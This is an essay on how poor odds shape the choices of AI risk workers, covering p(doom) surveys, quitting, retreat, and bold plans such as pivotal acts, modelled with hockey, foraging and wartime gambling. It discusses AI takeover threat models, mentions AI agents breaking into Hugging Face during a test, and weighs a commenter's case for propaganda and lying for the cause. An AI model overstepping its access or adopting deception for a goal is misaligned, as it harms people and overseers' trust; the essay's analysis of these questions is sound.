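# Hopelessness and the strategic choices of people who work on AI risk

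## Pessimism, hopelessness and the choices they affect

AI risk workers, paid or unpaid, try to lower the chance that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Some do technical research on how to make AI systems safe. Others work on policy, or organise protests and courses. Many think the effort will probably fail, and they disagree about what a person who thinks so should do.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad kinds of AI catastrophe. In one, people use very capable AI to make biological weapons or wreck infrastructure. In the other, people lose control of the AI itself. Most arguments about hopelessness concern loss of control. This worry starts with how AI is made. According to *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* (2026), developers cannot write down what an AI will want or check what it will do, and can only grow and shape it. Alignment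 is the task of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intended, and a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, 600 of them technical, up from about 400 in total in 2022. These are rough guesses based on staff pages and published work. One reader noticed that the author keeps revising the figures for past years upward and inferred that the current count is too low by 50 to 100%. The count also leaves out most volunteers and students.

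### p(doom)

People who work on AI risk often summarize their outlook as p(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to Wikipedia's *P(doom)*, the term began among AI researchers and in the rationalist community, a mostly online group interested in careful reasoning, and became prominent in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4.

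In September 2026, pessimism about AI risk reached a much larger audience. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies in a post of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. In a post reprinted in Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track to".

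Paul Christiano went further two months later. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems would be in charge on Earth and that nobody, including the US president, could stop them. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) also quotes a rough figure from the lecture of "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible. Christiano hopes the true risk is lower because he hopes governments will sharply slow development. In an interview published the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he rated takeover within one year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

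Estimates from other well-known figures vary widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said around 20%, Hinton 10 to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, 25% for things going "really, really badly". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, considers doom much less likely than nuclear war. Hinton told CNN that such numbers are a gut feeling.

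The best recent evidence of the field's own views is *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, in which 59 leaders at a February 2026 gathering gave their probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The organisers concede that the event attracts people who already worry about these risks, and one critic in the comments thought the guest list represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. Another commenter pointed to an earlier forecasting tournament, in which the middle 90% of answers on extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

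Some of this spread reflects real disagreement, and some comes from different meanings of "doom". Hubinger's 10% is for everyone dying within ten years. Christiano's even odds are for losing control within three years if nobody slows down. One participant in the survey discussion put AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that extinction would follow a takeover about a quarter of the time. That person's p(doom) is therefore about 35% if doom means takeover and about 9% if it means extinction. *Varieties of doom* includes a complaint about this ambiguity. Its writer used to answer "12%" in private but felt that the number matched no particular belief, and also objects to the idea that anyone above 10% is a "doomer" whose course of action is settled.

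### Low odds, no influence, and despair

That objection matters here, because p(doom) leaves out the thing a person most needs to know in deciding whether to carry on.

Two researchers, Anna and Beth, might both put the probability of doom at 95%. Anna thinks it would rise to 95.1% if she quit, while Beth thinks it would stay at 95% whatever she did. Both are pessimists, because they believe a good outcome is unlikely. Only Beth is hopeless in the strict sense of believing that nothing she can do will change the outcome. They would give the same estimate in a survey, but Anna has a very strong reason to keep working. If doom means that everyone dies, lowering its probability by a tenth of a percentage point saves about eight million lives on average. That is an absurdly large effect for one researcher, but even a ten-thousandth of it would save 800 lives.

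People can also be hopeless when they think the odds are good. Someone who puts the probability of doom at 10% is an optimist by the standards of the field, but she can still be as hopeless as Beth if she thinks that a handful of executives and officials will decide the outcome and that her own papers will make no difference.

Low odds of success limit how much a person can hope to contribute. Anna puts the chance of success at five percent, so her work can account for at most five percentage points. At Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the limit is a hundredth of a point. This helps explain why people slide from pessimism to hopelessness. But even a low limit is above zero, and concluding that one's own work contributes nothing requires a separate argument about how much that work matters.

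A worker can be correct that she has no influence but wrong that the outcome is settled. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts on the state of AI safety, defines losing as doom having become "both likely and effectively outside of our control", where "our" refers to the AI safety community. The series concludes that this has not happened. One reader objected that the definition was bad because other actors might still be able to steer, and the objection seems right.

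Despair is the feeling that goes with hopelessness, including the loss of motivation. It depends only loosely on what a person believes about the future. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum writer recalls reading Eliezer Yudkowsky's case for doom in 2022, finding it intellectually convincing, and doing little about it. The writer became afraid years later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. People who expect much the same future can feel very differently about it. In *Feelings about the end of the world*, one person has a couple of months of low mood and depression after AI progress is faster than they expected, while for another the danger only "clicked" in conversation with someone in a similar family situation.

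It is also unclear whether despair is more common in this field than in comparable jobs. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* reports hopelessness or depression among 29% of people in AI safety, and that 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. It also gives figures for academics, of whom 24 to 26.5% had symptoms of depression and 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The questions differ, so this is only a loose comparison. The 29% figure also doesn't measure how many people share Beth's belief, because "hopelessness or depression" is a question about mood.

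### Four things people do

Four kinds of behaviour come up again and again when AI risk workers argue about poor odds.

The most obvious effect of hopelessness is that people give up. For example, a policy analyst might abandon a bill on AI testing halfway through and take a job in insurance because she expects the world to end before the law takes effect.

Other people turn toward what is pleasant. Some make a hedonic retreat, leaving the work to enjoy the time they think is left. For example, a programmer might quit and spend his savings on travel. Perhaps more often, people stay in the field but do comfortable work, chosen because it is enjoyable or shows quick progress even though it does not bear on the main danger. A researcher might study a minor fault in today's chatbots because it is sure to produce a paper within months. Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research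 Institute (MIRI), made this charge against most of the field in a 2021 chat that MIRI published. He complained that people like projects "that they know will succeed and will result in a publishable paper", and that this rules out real research from the start. An anonymous participant replied that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Whether a project counts as comfortable work therefore depends on how hard one thinks the main problem is, so outsiders should be slow to apply the label.

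Hopelessness may also affect whether people choose desperate plans, which can be high-variance, unilateral or both. A high-variance plan has a wide spread of possible results, with more chance of both great success and serious harm. Unilateral action affects everyone but is taken by one person or group without the agreement of others. The two often occur together, as when a small group runs a campaign to terrify the public about AI without consulting anyone. The campaign might win a ban, but it might also convince a government that it has to build the technology first. Yudkowsky raised the second possibility in the same chat when someone suggested stoking public fear. He compared the idea to the syllogism "something must be done, this is something, therefore this must be done".

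Within days of that transcript appearing, Demaree (2021), in *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, assumed for the sake of argument that Yudkowsky was right and worked out what would follow. His list starts with milder measures, twenty times more money for research and an attempt to persuade OpenAI, and ends with the United States using every diplomatic, economic and military means against those who break the rules on AI research. Demaree admitted that most of these measures were "costly and/or destructive" and wanted to know first whether Yudkowsky was right. He has since withdrawn his endorsement of the piece.

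The last behaviour is treating ethical norms as expendable. For example, a scientist testifying before legislators might exaggerate an experiment's results because she thinks her honesty won't matter if everyone is dead.

These choices do not all come from the same belief. Beth has a reason to quit or to travel, but not to launch a desperate campaign, because she would expect that to change nothing either. Someone who launches one must think that ordinary work is useless but that something drastic might still succeed, so they are pessimistic but still have a good deal of hope. Lying to legislators for the cause requires the same hope, though a person could also lie without it because they feel that nothing matters any more.

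### From late 2021 to 2026

Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from the chat quoted above. In early September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from a group of invited people, nearly all anonymous, and MIRI (2021) posted the transcript on 11 November. Someone asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he were dictator. He first replied "I don't know", then called the situation "incredibly grim".

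Yudkowsky's reasons were mainly technical. He argued that if one careful group built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, others would build it between three months and two years later, and eventually one of them would run it recklessly. To prevent that, the first group would need an AI powerful enough to stop all the others, and he thought nobody knew how to align an AI that powerful in the time available. Success would take a "miracle", by which he meant some favourable fact about the world that he had got wrong. He could not say which miracle to expect, and he said that preparing for an unknown one probably looks like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The mainline is the course of events a person thinks most likely, and his idea was that people who act well while losing are better placed to succeed if a miracle happens.

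He did not tell anyone to stop working. He wanted research teams of trusted people who would keep their results private, less publication by the AI companies, and a greater number of exceptional researchers. In a preface, he passed on a warning from a fellow researcher, Andrew Critch, that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think it is impossible will not try it. Steve Omohundro, another participant, agreed with most of the specific points but was much more optimistic, because he thought engineers could use mathematical proof to keep AI systems within safe limits. MIRI later published a series of such debates, with Christiano among the main opponents.

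The mood since then has darkened, though not evenly:

- In April 2022 Yudkowsky gave the phrase about dignity a post of its own.
- In 2023, after GPT-4, Hinton and his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio began to warn the public.
- In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research toward advocacy.
- In August 2025 Nate Soares of MIRI said "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technical safeguards in place. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) called the mood "a sort of fatalism".
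- In April 2026 the question "Have we already lost?" seemed unavoidable to a writer who still answered no.
- In September 2026 Coxon resigned and Hubinger backed the warning.
- In November 2026 the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote that transformative events might come "within months rather than years", as Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, explained after hearing Christiano's interview.

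According to the summary in MIRI's index, Christiano expected in the 2021 debates that AI would grow in power gradually and predictably over the coming decades. Five years later he spoke of roughly even odds within three years. In the same weeks, he urged the AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models from theft.

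## The case for stepping back from the work

People often leave worthwhile jobs. A surgeon who retires at 55 could have saved more patients by working until 65, but few people would say she did wrong. People who work on AI risk also have only one life, and the work can take up their evenings, keep them from better-paid jobs and sometimes damage their health. Each of them is a small part of the effort, and some could hand over to people who would do the job better. These reasons don't depend on p(doom), which is partly why they make a stronger case for stopping than hopelessness does.

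Worley (2026), in *Giving Up on Saving the World*, describes a similar case. After online chats with Yudkowsky in 2001, Worley decided at 19 to protect the world from superintelligent AI, and for years worked on this on nights and weekends alongside a job at a startup. By 2020 Worley was more interested in philosophy than in AI safety engineering, and spent the next years on a book about it. Worley then had a fourth concussion and took on a bigger role at work. Meanwhile, the most promising work seemed to have moved to policy and politics, which Worley had long avoided.

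Worley gave up the ambition to be the one who averts the danger from AI, which is less than the title suggests. Worley still thinks people can avert it, still calls and writes to elected representatives, and plans to keep contributing. Worley points out that many people working together saved the ozone layer and dealt with the Y2K computer bug, and that the future very rarely depends on one person.

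nonplus (2026), in *I won't be able to avert catastrophe*, posted two weeks later, sounds much more desperate. The writer feels like a man in a boat pushing a huge tanker with a stick, and wants to give up. Anger and panic follow, then grief, much of it about children the writer hopes to have. But the post ends in gratitude and "grim determination". The writer refuses to take responsibility for whether things go well, thinks that their own efforts will almost certainly not be decisive, and wants to make a serious effort anyway. So neither of these two people has stopped, though anyone who read only the titles would think that both had.

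### Poor odds, small effects and exhaustion

People who want to stop often give several reasons at once: we are probably doomed, I can't change that, and I'm exhausted. It helps to consider these separately because they justify different choices.

Poor odds justify very little by themselves, as Anna's example showed. Suppose a researcher's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million, whether from 20% to 19.9999% or from 95% to 94.9999%. With eight billion people alive, the career saves 8,000 lives on average in both cases. *EU Maximizing in a Gloomy World* makes the same point and credits it to Greenblatt.

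This is an average, and in 999,999 cases out of a million the researcher's career changes nothing. So nonplus can be right that their work will almost certainly not be decisive and still have a very strong reason to do it.

A pessimist might answer that a cut of one in a million is harder to achieve when things are worse. That's a fair point, and the result depends on what one holds fixed:

| What the career does | Lives saved on average if the risk is 20% | Lives saved on average if the risk is 95% |
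|---|---|---|
| Lowers the risk by one in a million | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Removes a millionth of the existing risk | 1,600 | 7,600 |
| Raises the chance of survival by a millionth of itself | 6,400 | 400 |

In the second row, the pessimist has more reason to work than the optimist. In the third row she has much less, though saving 400 lives is still a lot for one career. At Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the figure in the third row would fall below one life, which could be a reason to stop, but a risk of 95% is far too low to justify stopping on those grounds.

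The more serious reason for stopping is that one's own work adds little. The usual argument is that somebody else would do the job. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) tries to allow for this by assuming that only 30% of a new researcher's contribution would be lost if that person never took the job. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, calls the figure a judgment call. Hazem's only evidence is that applications to MATS, a large training programme, grow 1.8-fold each year, while the number of people who end up doing research grows only 1.25-fold. Hazem takes this to mean that new researchers are not fully replaceable. It could just as easily mean the opposite, since there are more and more rejected applicants who could fill each place.

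Cutting the risk by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average. A worker whose replacement would be 95% as good as she is accounts for only 400 of those lives, so if she could do much more good elsewhere, she should probably go. But a worker who is 90% sure that her work achieves nothing, and thinks it otherwise cuts the risk by that much, still saves 800 lives on average. Having little effect is a good reason to stop only if a worker is close to certain of it or has something better to do.

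Exhaustion is a good reason to rest, cut hours or change jobs, whatever a researcher thinks the odds of catastrophe are. Someone with a p(doom) of 5% can be just as tired as someone at 95%. Yudkowsky, who has himself decided to work less hard, wrote in 2022 that nobody can fight at maximum effort all the time. A tired person may mistake her tiredness for evidence about the future, and a month off is an easy way to check whether she has.

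### How far to trust the 8,000

The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how much a career in AI safety lowers the risk, and the published guesses vary widely. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a "microdoom" as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe and estimates that one extra career averts 49 of them, which would be about 390,000 lives. Its author calls the model behind this estimate "extremely naive and simple". *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* gives a low estimate of about 40 years of life saved for each year of work and a middle estimate of about a million, which is 25,000 times as high.

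Hazem estimated that a new researcher does as much good as someone who gives $5.1 million a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the cheapest ways to save lives. The estimate relies on Hazem's assumption that every doubling of total research effort removes 5% of the risk. Hazem took that range of numbers from a forum comment and admits that nobody has tested it. Six weeks after the post appeared, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety noticed that Hazem had given the group's estimate of catastrophe as 0.75%, when the real figure was 25%. Hazem could not remember where 0.75% had come from. The correction makes safety work look more valuable, but an error by a factor of 33 in one of the easiest numbers to look up makes the others harder to trust.

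Some of these estimates also divide the achievements of the whole field by the number of people in it, which overstates what a newcomer would add. As a commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* explained, if 1,000 researchers have some chance of averting disaster, 500 probably have well over half that chance, so the last person to join adds less than the average.

The most worrying problem is that the work may do harm. Yudkowsky, commenting on Hazem's post, wrote that the hard part is making one's effect positive at all, because even worthless research takes up other people's attention. Michael Dickens added that much past safety research probably made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Such harms can easily outweigh the benefit in the original calculation. Suppose a researcher has a 55% chance of lowering the risk by ten in a million and a 45% chance of raising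 it by the same amount. On average she lowers it by one in a million and saves 8,000 lives. If the chances are reversed, she causes 8,000 deaths on average. Few people could say with confidence which case describes them. Anyone who concludes that she is probably doing harm should stop that work at once, however good or bad the overall odds.

People sometimes get far bigger numbers by counting future generations. Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, if Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that this seemingly small cut is enormous. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the risk of extinction must fall below about two in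 a million per century. Many people who make such arguments put the risk for this century alone at 15 to 20%. The 8,000 figure avoids this objection because it counts only people alive now.

So the sum is a good reply to the claim that poor odds make effort pointless, but a poor estimate of what any actual person achieves. It also doesn't settle how much that person owes. Thorstad mentions personal prerogatives among the ways to resist such calculations. A prerogative lets people give their own lives extra weight, even when a strict count of benefits would go against it. Most people grant it to the surgeon, and it is hard to see why AI risk workers should be an exception.

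### Replies to the wish to retreat

An argument against retreat appeared in 2022 on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place. Its writer assumed that the world is probably doomed and has ten years left, and asked whether people should go home to their families and do whatever they like. The writer thought this an awful plan, because nobody would be left to make use of a favourable surprise. The writer also argued that many different goals have similar best first steps, such as gathering resources, learning things and building good organisations, so plans that are good for a doomed world are mostly good for a hopeful one too.

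This argument is convincing against everyone leaving the field. It is weaker against one person leaving, since the others would still be there and she could return if the news improved. How easily she could return depends on how much time is left. A researcher who spends two years away from a field that changes every month might miss the surprise.

Commenting under Worley's post, Vladimir Nesov reasoned that if nothing one does matters, giving up doesn't matter either, so one might as well keep taking steps in the right direction. For Beth, who puts the chance of doom at 95% whatever she does, this is only half right. By her own estimate, quitting would not change the outcome, but it might give her more sleep and more time with her children. Nesov's argument works when carrying on takes almost no time or effort, so it supports calling a representative twice a year but not working sixty hours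 a week in a job she hates. Nesov seems aware of this, and distinguishes working on something full time from keeping it up in the background.

The best-known practical advice comes from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI. His *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) recommends a life that makes sense whether or not disaster comes, even for people who think disaster is both likely and near. He advises them to save money, have children if they want them, stay healthy, and avoid running up debts they hope never to repay. A normal future might still arrive, and people who have not prepared for one will feel the strain long before it does. People with money and good health can also do more if a chance to help comes later.

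Expected timelines have shortened since 2023, but the advice about money still largely holds. A person who accepts Christiano's rough estimate of a 50% chance that people lose control within three years might spend his savings on a three-year holiday. He would still have about an even chance of coming home broke with people still in control.

Mowshowitz's advice is a much stronger argument against hedonic retreat than against quitting. A policy analyst who leaves for a job in insurance, pays into a pension and raises two children is following nearly all of it. Mowshowitz would prefer to go down fighting, but others can reasonably feel differently. Secular Solstice's *For Every Ailment* recommends a middle course, in which people mix in plenty of play from today instead of doing all their work now in the hope of a reward decades later.

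### Whether the retreat would be enjoyable

Mowshowitz also doubts that people who retreat would enjoy it for long. Living for fun might work for a month or perhaps a year, but then it "rings hollow" and dread sets in. This is a guess based on introspection, and Mowshowitz acknowledges that people differ. A philosopher had already developed a similar idea without considering AI.

In *The Afterlife*, lectures that became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. Scheffler asks readers to imagine living a normal span while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Cancer researchers would probably lose heart, since a cure may be decades away and would help hardly anyone if it came. Yet they work happily now, even though they know they may die before anyone finds a cure.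 Scheffler concludes that in some ways humanity's survival matters more to people than their own.

The asteroid kills everyone's friends and children, which might explain the gloom. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and nobody dies early. People still sink into apathy and even lose interest in sex. The main character tries to enjoy food, wine and books, but finds that pleasure comes rarely and feels much like pain. Scheffler first says that comfort and pleasure would be affected least, but then takes James's darker picture seriously. People think of a good meal or a good book as part of a good life, and perhaps they think of a good life as part of a history that continues. If so, the programmer who quits to travel because he believes the world is ending will find that the same belief spoils the trip.

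Timmerman argues in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* that much of this gloom would be a mistake. Timmerman imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and no photographs will survive. Halfway through carving it, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as they would have otherwise, so it is hard to see why it should now be worth less. Timmerman thinks that most people's projects mainly benefit people who are already alive, and that people could replace many of their other projects with something equally meaningful.

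The objection seems right about Alice, but it concerns how people ought to feel, and whether the programmer enjoys his trip depends on how he does feel. Scheffler has little evidence about that beyond a novel and some careful imagining, as he freely admits in the lectures. The post by nonplus gives a little evidence from someone who really expects catastrophe. Its writer grieves over future children but takes intense pleasure in crisp sheets, frying onions and an album on good headphones, all of which a person can enjoy after work. This fits Scheffler's first thought, that simple pleasures would survive best, and counts against the bleaker one.

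Scheffler's characters know that the end is coming and can do nothing about it. Most AI risk workers are neither certain of extinction nor powerless to prevent it. The prospect of extinction makes long-term cancer research pointless, but it gives people more reason to try to prevent it. A worker who retreats while she still has some influence therefore gives up one of the few long-term projects that the danger makes more worthwhile.

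## The case for riskier plans when the odds are poor

Some people who think the odds are poor keep working but expect careful papers and modest bills to fall short. They would rather back a plan that might achieve far more, even if it could also go badly wrong. They care about the outcome as much as anyone, but they see little use in caution if the cautious plan will fail.

### Why a wider spread can help

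One can model the argument by scoring a plan's result on a scale where humanity survives only if the score is above some threshold, T. Before anyone tries the plan, its possible scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean m and standard deviation s. The chance of success then depends only on (T − m)/s, the number of standard deviations from the mean up to the threshold, and the chance rises as this number falls.

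Let the threshold T be 3. A cautious plan with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 is three spreads short of the threshold and has a 0.13% chance of success. A bolder plan with the same mean and a spread of 2 is only one and a half spreads short and has a 6.7% chance, about fifty times as high. Bold plans are often worse on average, but even with a mean of −0.5, this one would have a 4.0% chance. Its mean would have to drop to −3 before the two plans were equally likely to succeed.

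The bold plan also makes terrible results much more likely. With a mean of −0.5 and a spread of 2, it has about an 11% chance of scoring below −3, compared with 0.13% for the cautious plan. This doesn't count against the bold plan in this threshold model, because scores of −3 and 2.9 are both failures.

A wider spread does harm when the mean is already above the threshold:

| Mean (threshold = 3) | Chance of success, spread 1 | Chance of success, spread 2 |
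|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.02% | 4.0% |
| 0 | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% |

So people with different values of p(doom) should often disagree about bold plans, even if they agree about everything else. Anna gives success a 5% chance, and a plan that doubled the spread without changing the mean would raise that to about 21%. The median leader in the February 2026 survey put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 25%, which leaves 75% for success. If the median leader is right, the same plan would lower the chance of success to about 63%.

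### Losing teams

Coaches face this problem too. In *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, Skinner (2011) uses the same formula to work out when a weaker team should gamble, replacing the distance to the threshold with the expected gap between the two scores.

*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (Skinner and Goldman, 2015) gives an example. A player has ten shots in a contest with a friend. She can take them all from close in, where she makes 60% of them for two points each, or all from further out, where she makes 40% for three points each. Either way she averages 12 points. If her friend has already scored 17, she has a 4.6% chance of beating him with the short shots and a 16.6% chance with the long ones. If he has scored only 7, she has a 94.5% chance with the short shots and an 83.3% chance with the long ones.

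Long shots can be worth taking even when they lower the average. Skinner considers a team that makes half of its two-point shots but only 30% of its three-pointers, so switching to three-pointers lowers its average score by a tenth. Against a slightly better opponent, the team should still switch once it trails by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left, or about eight points with twenty possessions to go.

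The best-known case comes from ice hockey, where a team that is losing near the end can replace its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used data from a season of the North American professional league to work out when to do it. In normal play, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. Without a goalkeeper, the losing team triples its own chance to 1.97%, but its opponent's chance rises more than sixfold, to 4.30%. On average, the move puts the team further behind, but a team that is one goal down gains a lot by equalising and hardly cares whether it loses by one goal or two.

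Asness and Brown started from the last ten seconds and worked backwards. At each step, they compared the league points a team could expect from removing the goalkeeper now with those it could expect from waiting. They found that a team should remove the goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left if it is one goal down, and with 13 minutes left if it is two goals down. Coaches usually wait until the last minute or so. Compared with never removing the goalkeeper, the best timing adds about four league points over a season, which would have changed who reached the playoffs that year.

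Asness and Brown suspect that coaches wait so long to remove the goalkeeper because they are protecting their reputations. A coach who does it with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will get all the blame, while one who waits and loses 2–1 can say that the players tried hard and had bad luck. Something similar could happen in AI safety. Nobody would blame a research group for publishing sound papers right up to the end, but a group that tried something strange and failed would look foolish. This is partly what Yudkowsky is complaining about when he criticizes projects that people "know will succeed".

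### Hungry animals and losing wars

Biologists have applied the same reasoning to small birds in winter, which need a certain amount of energy to survive the night. In 1981 David Stephens worked out that a bird should choose a steady source of food unless it expects to fall short, in which case it should choose a variable one. Biologists call this the energy-budget rule.

*Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002) describes an experiment in which juncos, small North American birds, could choose between three seeds every time and an even chance of six seeds or none. They preferred the steady option at 19°C, when three seeds were enough to keep up their weight, but switched to the gamble at 1°C, when three were too few.

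Other experiments, including two that changed how much food starlings received, have often failed to find this effect. Bateson calls the overall support patchy. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) argues that biologists should expect some of these failures. A very well-fed bird will survive whatever it chooses, and a bird far short of what it needs will almost certainly die either way, so neither gains much by choosing correctly. This argument is reasonable, but it also makes the rule harder to refute.

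The same is true of plans for preventing a catastrophe. In the threshold model, doubling the spread of possible outcomes helps most when the ordinary plan has about a 9% chance of success, adding about 16 percentage points. At Yampolskiy's 99.99% chance of doom, it adds only about three. The most pessimistic people therefore have less to gain from riskier plans than people who are very worried but less pessimistic, although three points would still be an enormous gain for the world.

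Some evidence suggests that people behave like the juncos. In *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*, de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) analysed monthly surveys of 472 adults in France and the UK. The surveys asked people to choose seven times between an even chance of €800 and a certain sum, which ranged from €100 to €700. People took fewer gambles as they felt poorer, but took more again at the very bottom. Among the 5% of answers from people who felt most at risk of destitution or of losing their home or job, 12% chose more than four of the seven gambles, compared with 6% of all answers. But 24% refused every gamble, compared with 17% overall. Desperation therefore seems to make some people more willing to take risks and others less willing.

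This pattern did not appear when de Courson and colleagues measured poverty by income and unavoidable bills. People's own sense of how poor they are may be a better measure, since it also reflects savings and prospects. Or people may respond to how desperate they feel, even when their situation doesn't justify it. That would matter for people who work on AI risk, because they can't look up the true odds. However, the survey used imaginary money, and the study can't show whether the fear or the taste for gambling came first.

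Leaders who are losing a war have a similar reason to gamble. In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) start from the fact that citizens know less than their leaders and can't tell whether a decision to fight was sensible. Citizens therefore judge the decision by its result and remove leaders who lose. This discourages reckless wars, but it also means that a leader who is already losing may keep fighting when well-informed citizens would stop, because he would lose office if he made peace and might keep it by fighting on.

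*Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows that leaders who expect to lose can have a motive to take risks even when everyone has the same information. Its example is Germany's decision on 9 January 1917 to begin unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. By then German generals and politicians expected to lose a long war, and the ruling class feared that anything less than a profitable peace would lead to revolution. The submarines might force Britain to negotiate within months, but they would probably bring the United States into the war.

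The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the submarine campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, the Admiralty asked what he expected to happen by autumn if Germany did not use its submarines. Goemans and Fey argue that the campaign made both victory and total defeat more likely without improving Germany's prospects on average. The United States declared war in April 1917, and the German monarchy fell the following year. That doesn't show that the leaders misjudged their own interests, since a gamble with a low chance of success will usually fail even when it is worth taking.

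But the leaders were gambling with millions of other people's lives to keep their own positions. The threshold applied only to them, and most Germans would have been better off with an early, disappointing peace. People who defend bold plans to reduce AI risk can fairly reply that their case is different. If everyone is going to die, everyone faces the same threshold, and the person taking the gamble wants what the rest of the world wants. This reply is convincing only if doom is very likely, because otherwise other people have a good future to lose.

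### Bold plans against AI risk

The most ambitious idea of this kind is the pivotal act, a single step that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI. The term comes from Yudkowsky and MIRI, who usually mean a step that a group would take with the help of its own very powerful AI.

The idea follows from Yudkowsky's 2021 warning that a careful group's rivals would soon build AGI too. Making the average AI company somewhat more careful would not be enough, since a single reckless one could still kill everyone. If this is right, most ordinary safety work makes AI development safer but not safe enough to prevent catastrophe, and only ending the race would. Supporters add that it should be easier to align an AI for one limited task than to make it a good ruler of the world.

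A pivotal act could turn out very well or very badly. It might give researchers decades to solve alignment properly. But an AI powerful enough to stop every rival is also powerful enough to kill everyone if its makers have aligned it badly, and governments might treat the attempt as an act of war. These dangers add little to what someone already expects if she thinks everyone will otherwise die within a few years, but they could easily be worse than the original problem for someone who puts the chance of doom at 10%.

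Some of these plans don't need a powerful AI. Under Yudkowsky's April 2022 post about dying with dignity, one commenter suggested using mass propaganda to get people to cooperate, perhaps in stopping the supply of computer chips indefinitely, to buy time for something unexpectedly good to happen. The commenter thought that dignity would not matter once humans were extinct, and would accept breaking ethical rules to raise the chance of success by about one in 100,000. Asked how likely such plans were to work, the commenter admitted that the odds were low and admitted to not being good at judging probabilities below 1%.

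A plan that compromises one's ethics for a one in 100,000 chance of saving all 8 billion people would save 80,000 lives on average, though the odds sound too poor to justify it. Most people would tell a lie to save a town of 80,000, and would think badly of someone who let the town die rather than lie.

This argument depends less on poor odds than it seems to. The gain from the lie is just as large when doom is unlikely, so an optimist has as much reason to tell it as a pessimist does. Poor odds matter more to the downsides the lie might have. An optimist caught lying to legislators loses trust she would need for many years, while someone who expects the world to end soon may think she has no use for that trust.

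### What the model assumes

The threshold model assumes that people know how good each plan is on average and how widely its results vary. Asness and Brown could count the goals scored in 2,206 minutes of hockey with one goalkeeper off the ice, but nobody has a record of past attempts to stop an AI race, so anyone comparing two plans has to guess both numbers and may guess wrong.

The hockey analogy also assumes one decision-maker, the coach. Many people could each launch a bold plan against AI risk without asking the others, and a plan that looks good to one of them may ruin what another is doing.

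Finally, the model assumes that there is nothing further to lose, so all failures are equally bad. This is nearly true for a losing hockey team in the last minutes, and the coach can send the goalkeeper back on if the team equalises. It is not true if a failed plan uses up money, allies or public trust that could have gone towards another attempt, or ruins a future that would otherwise have turned out well.

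## The case for accepting poor odds and keeping one's standards

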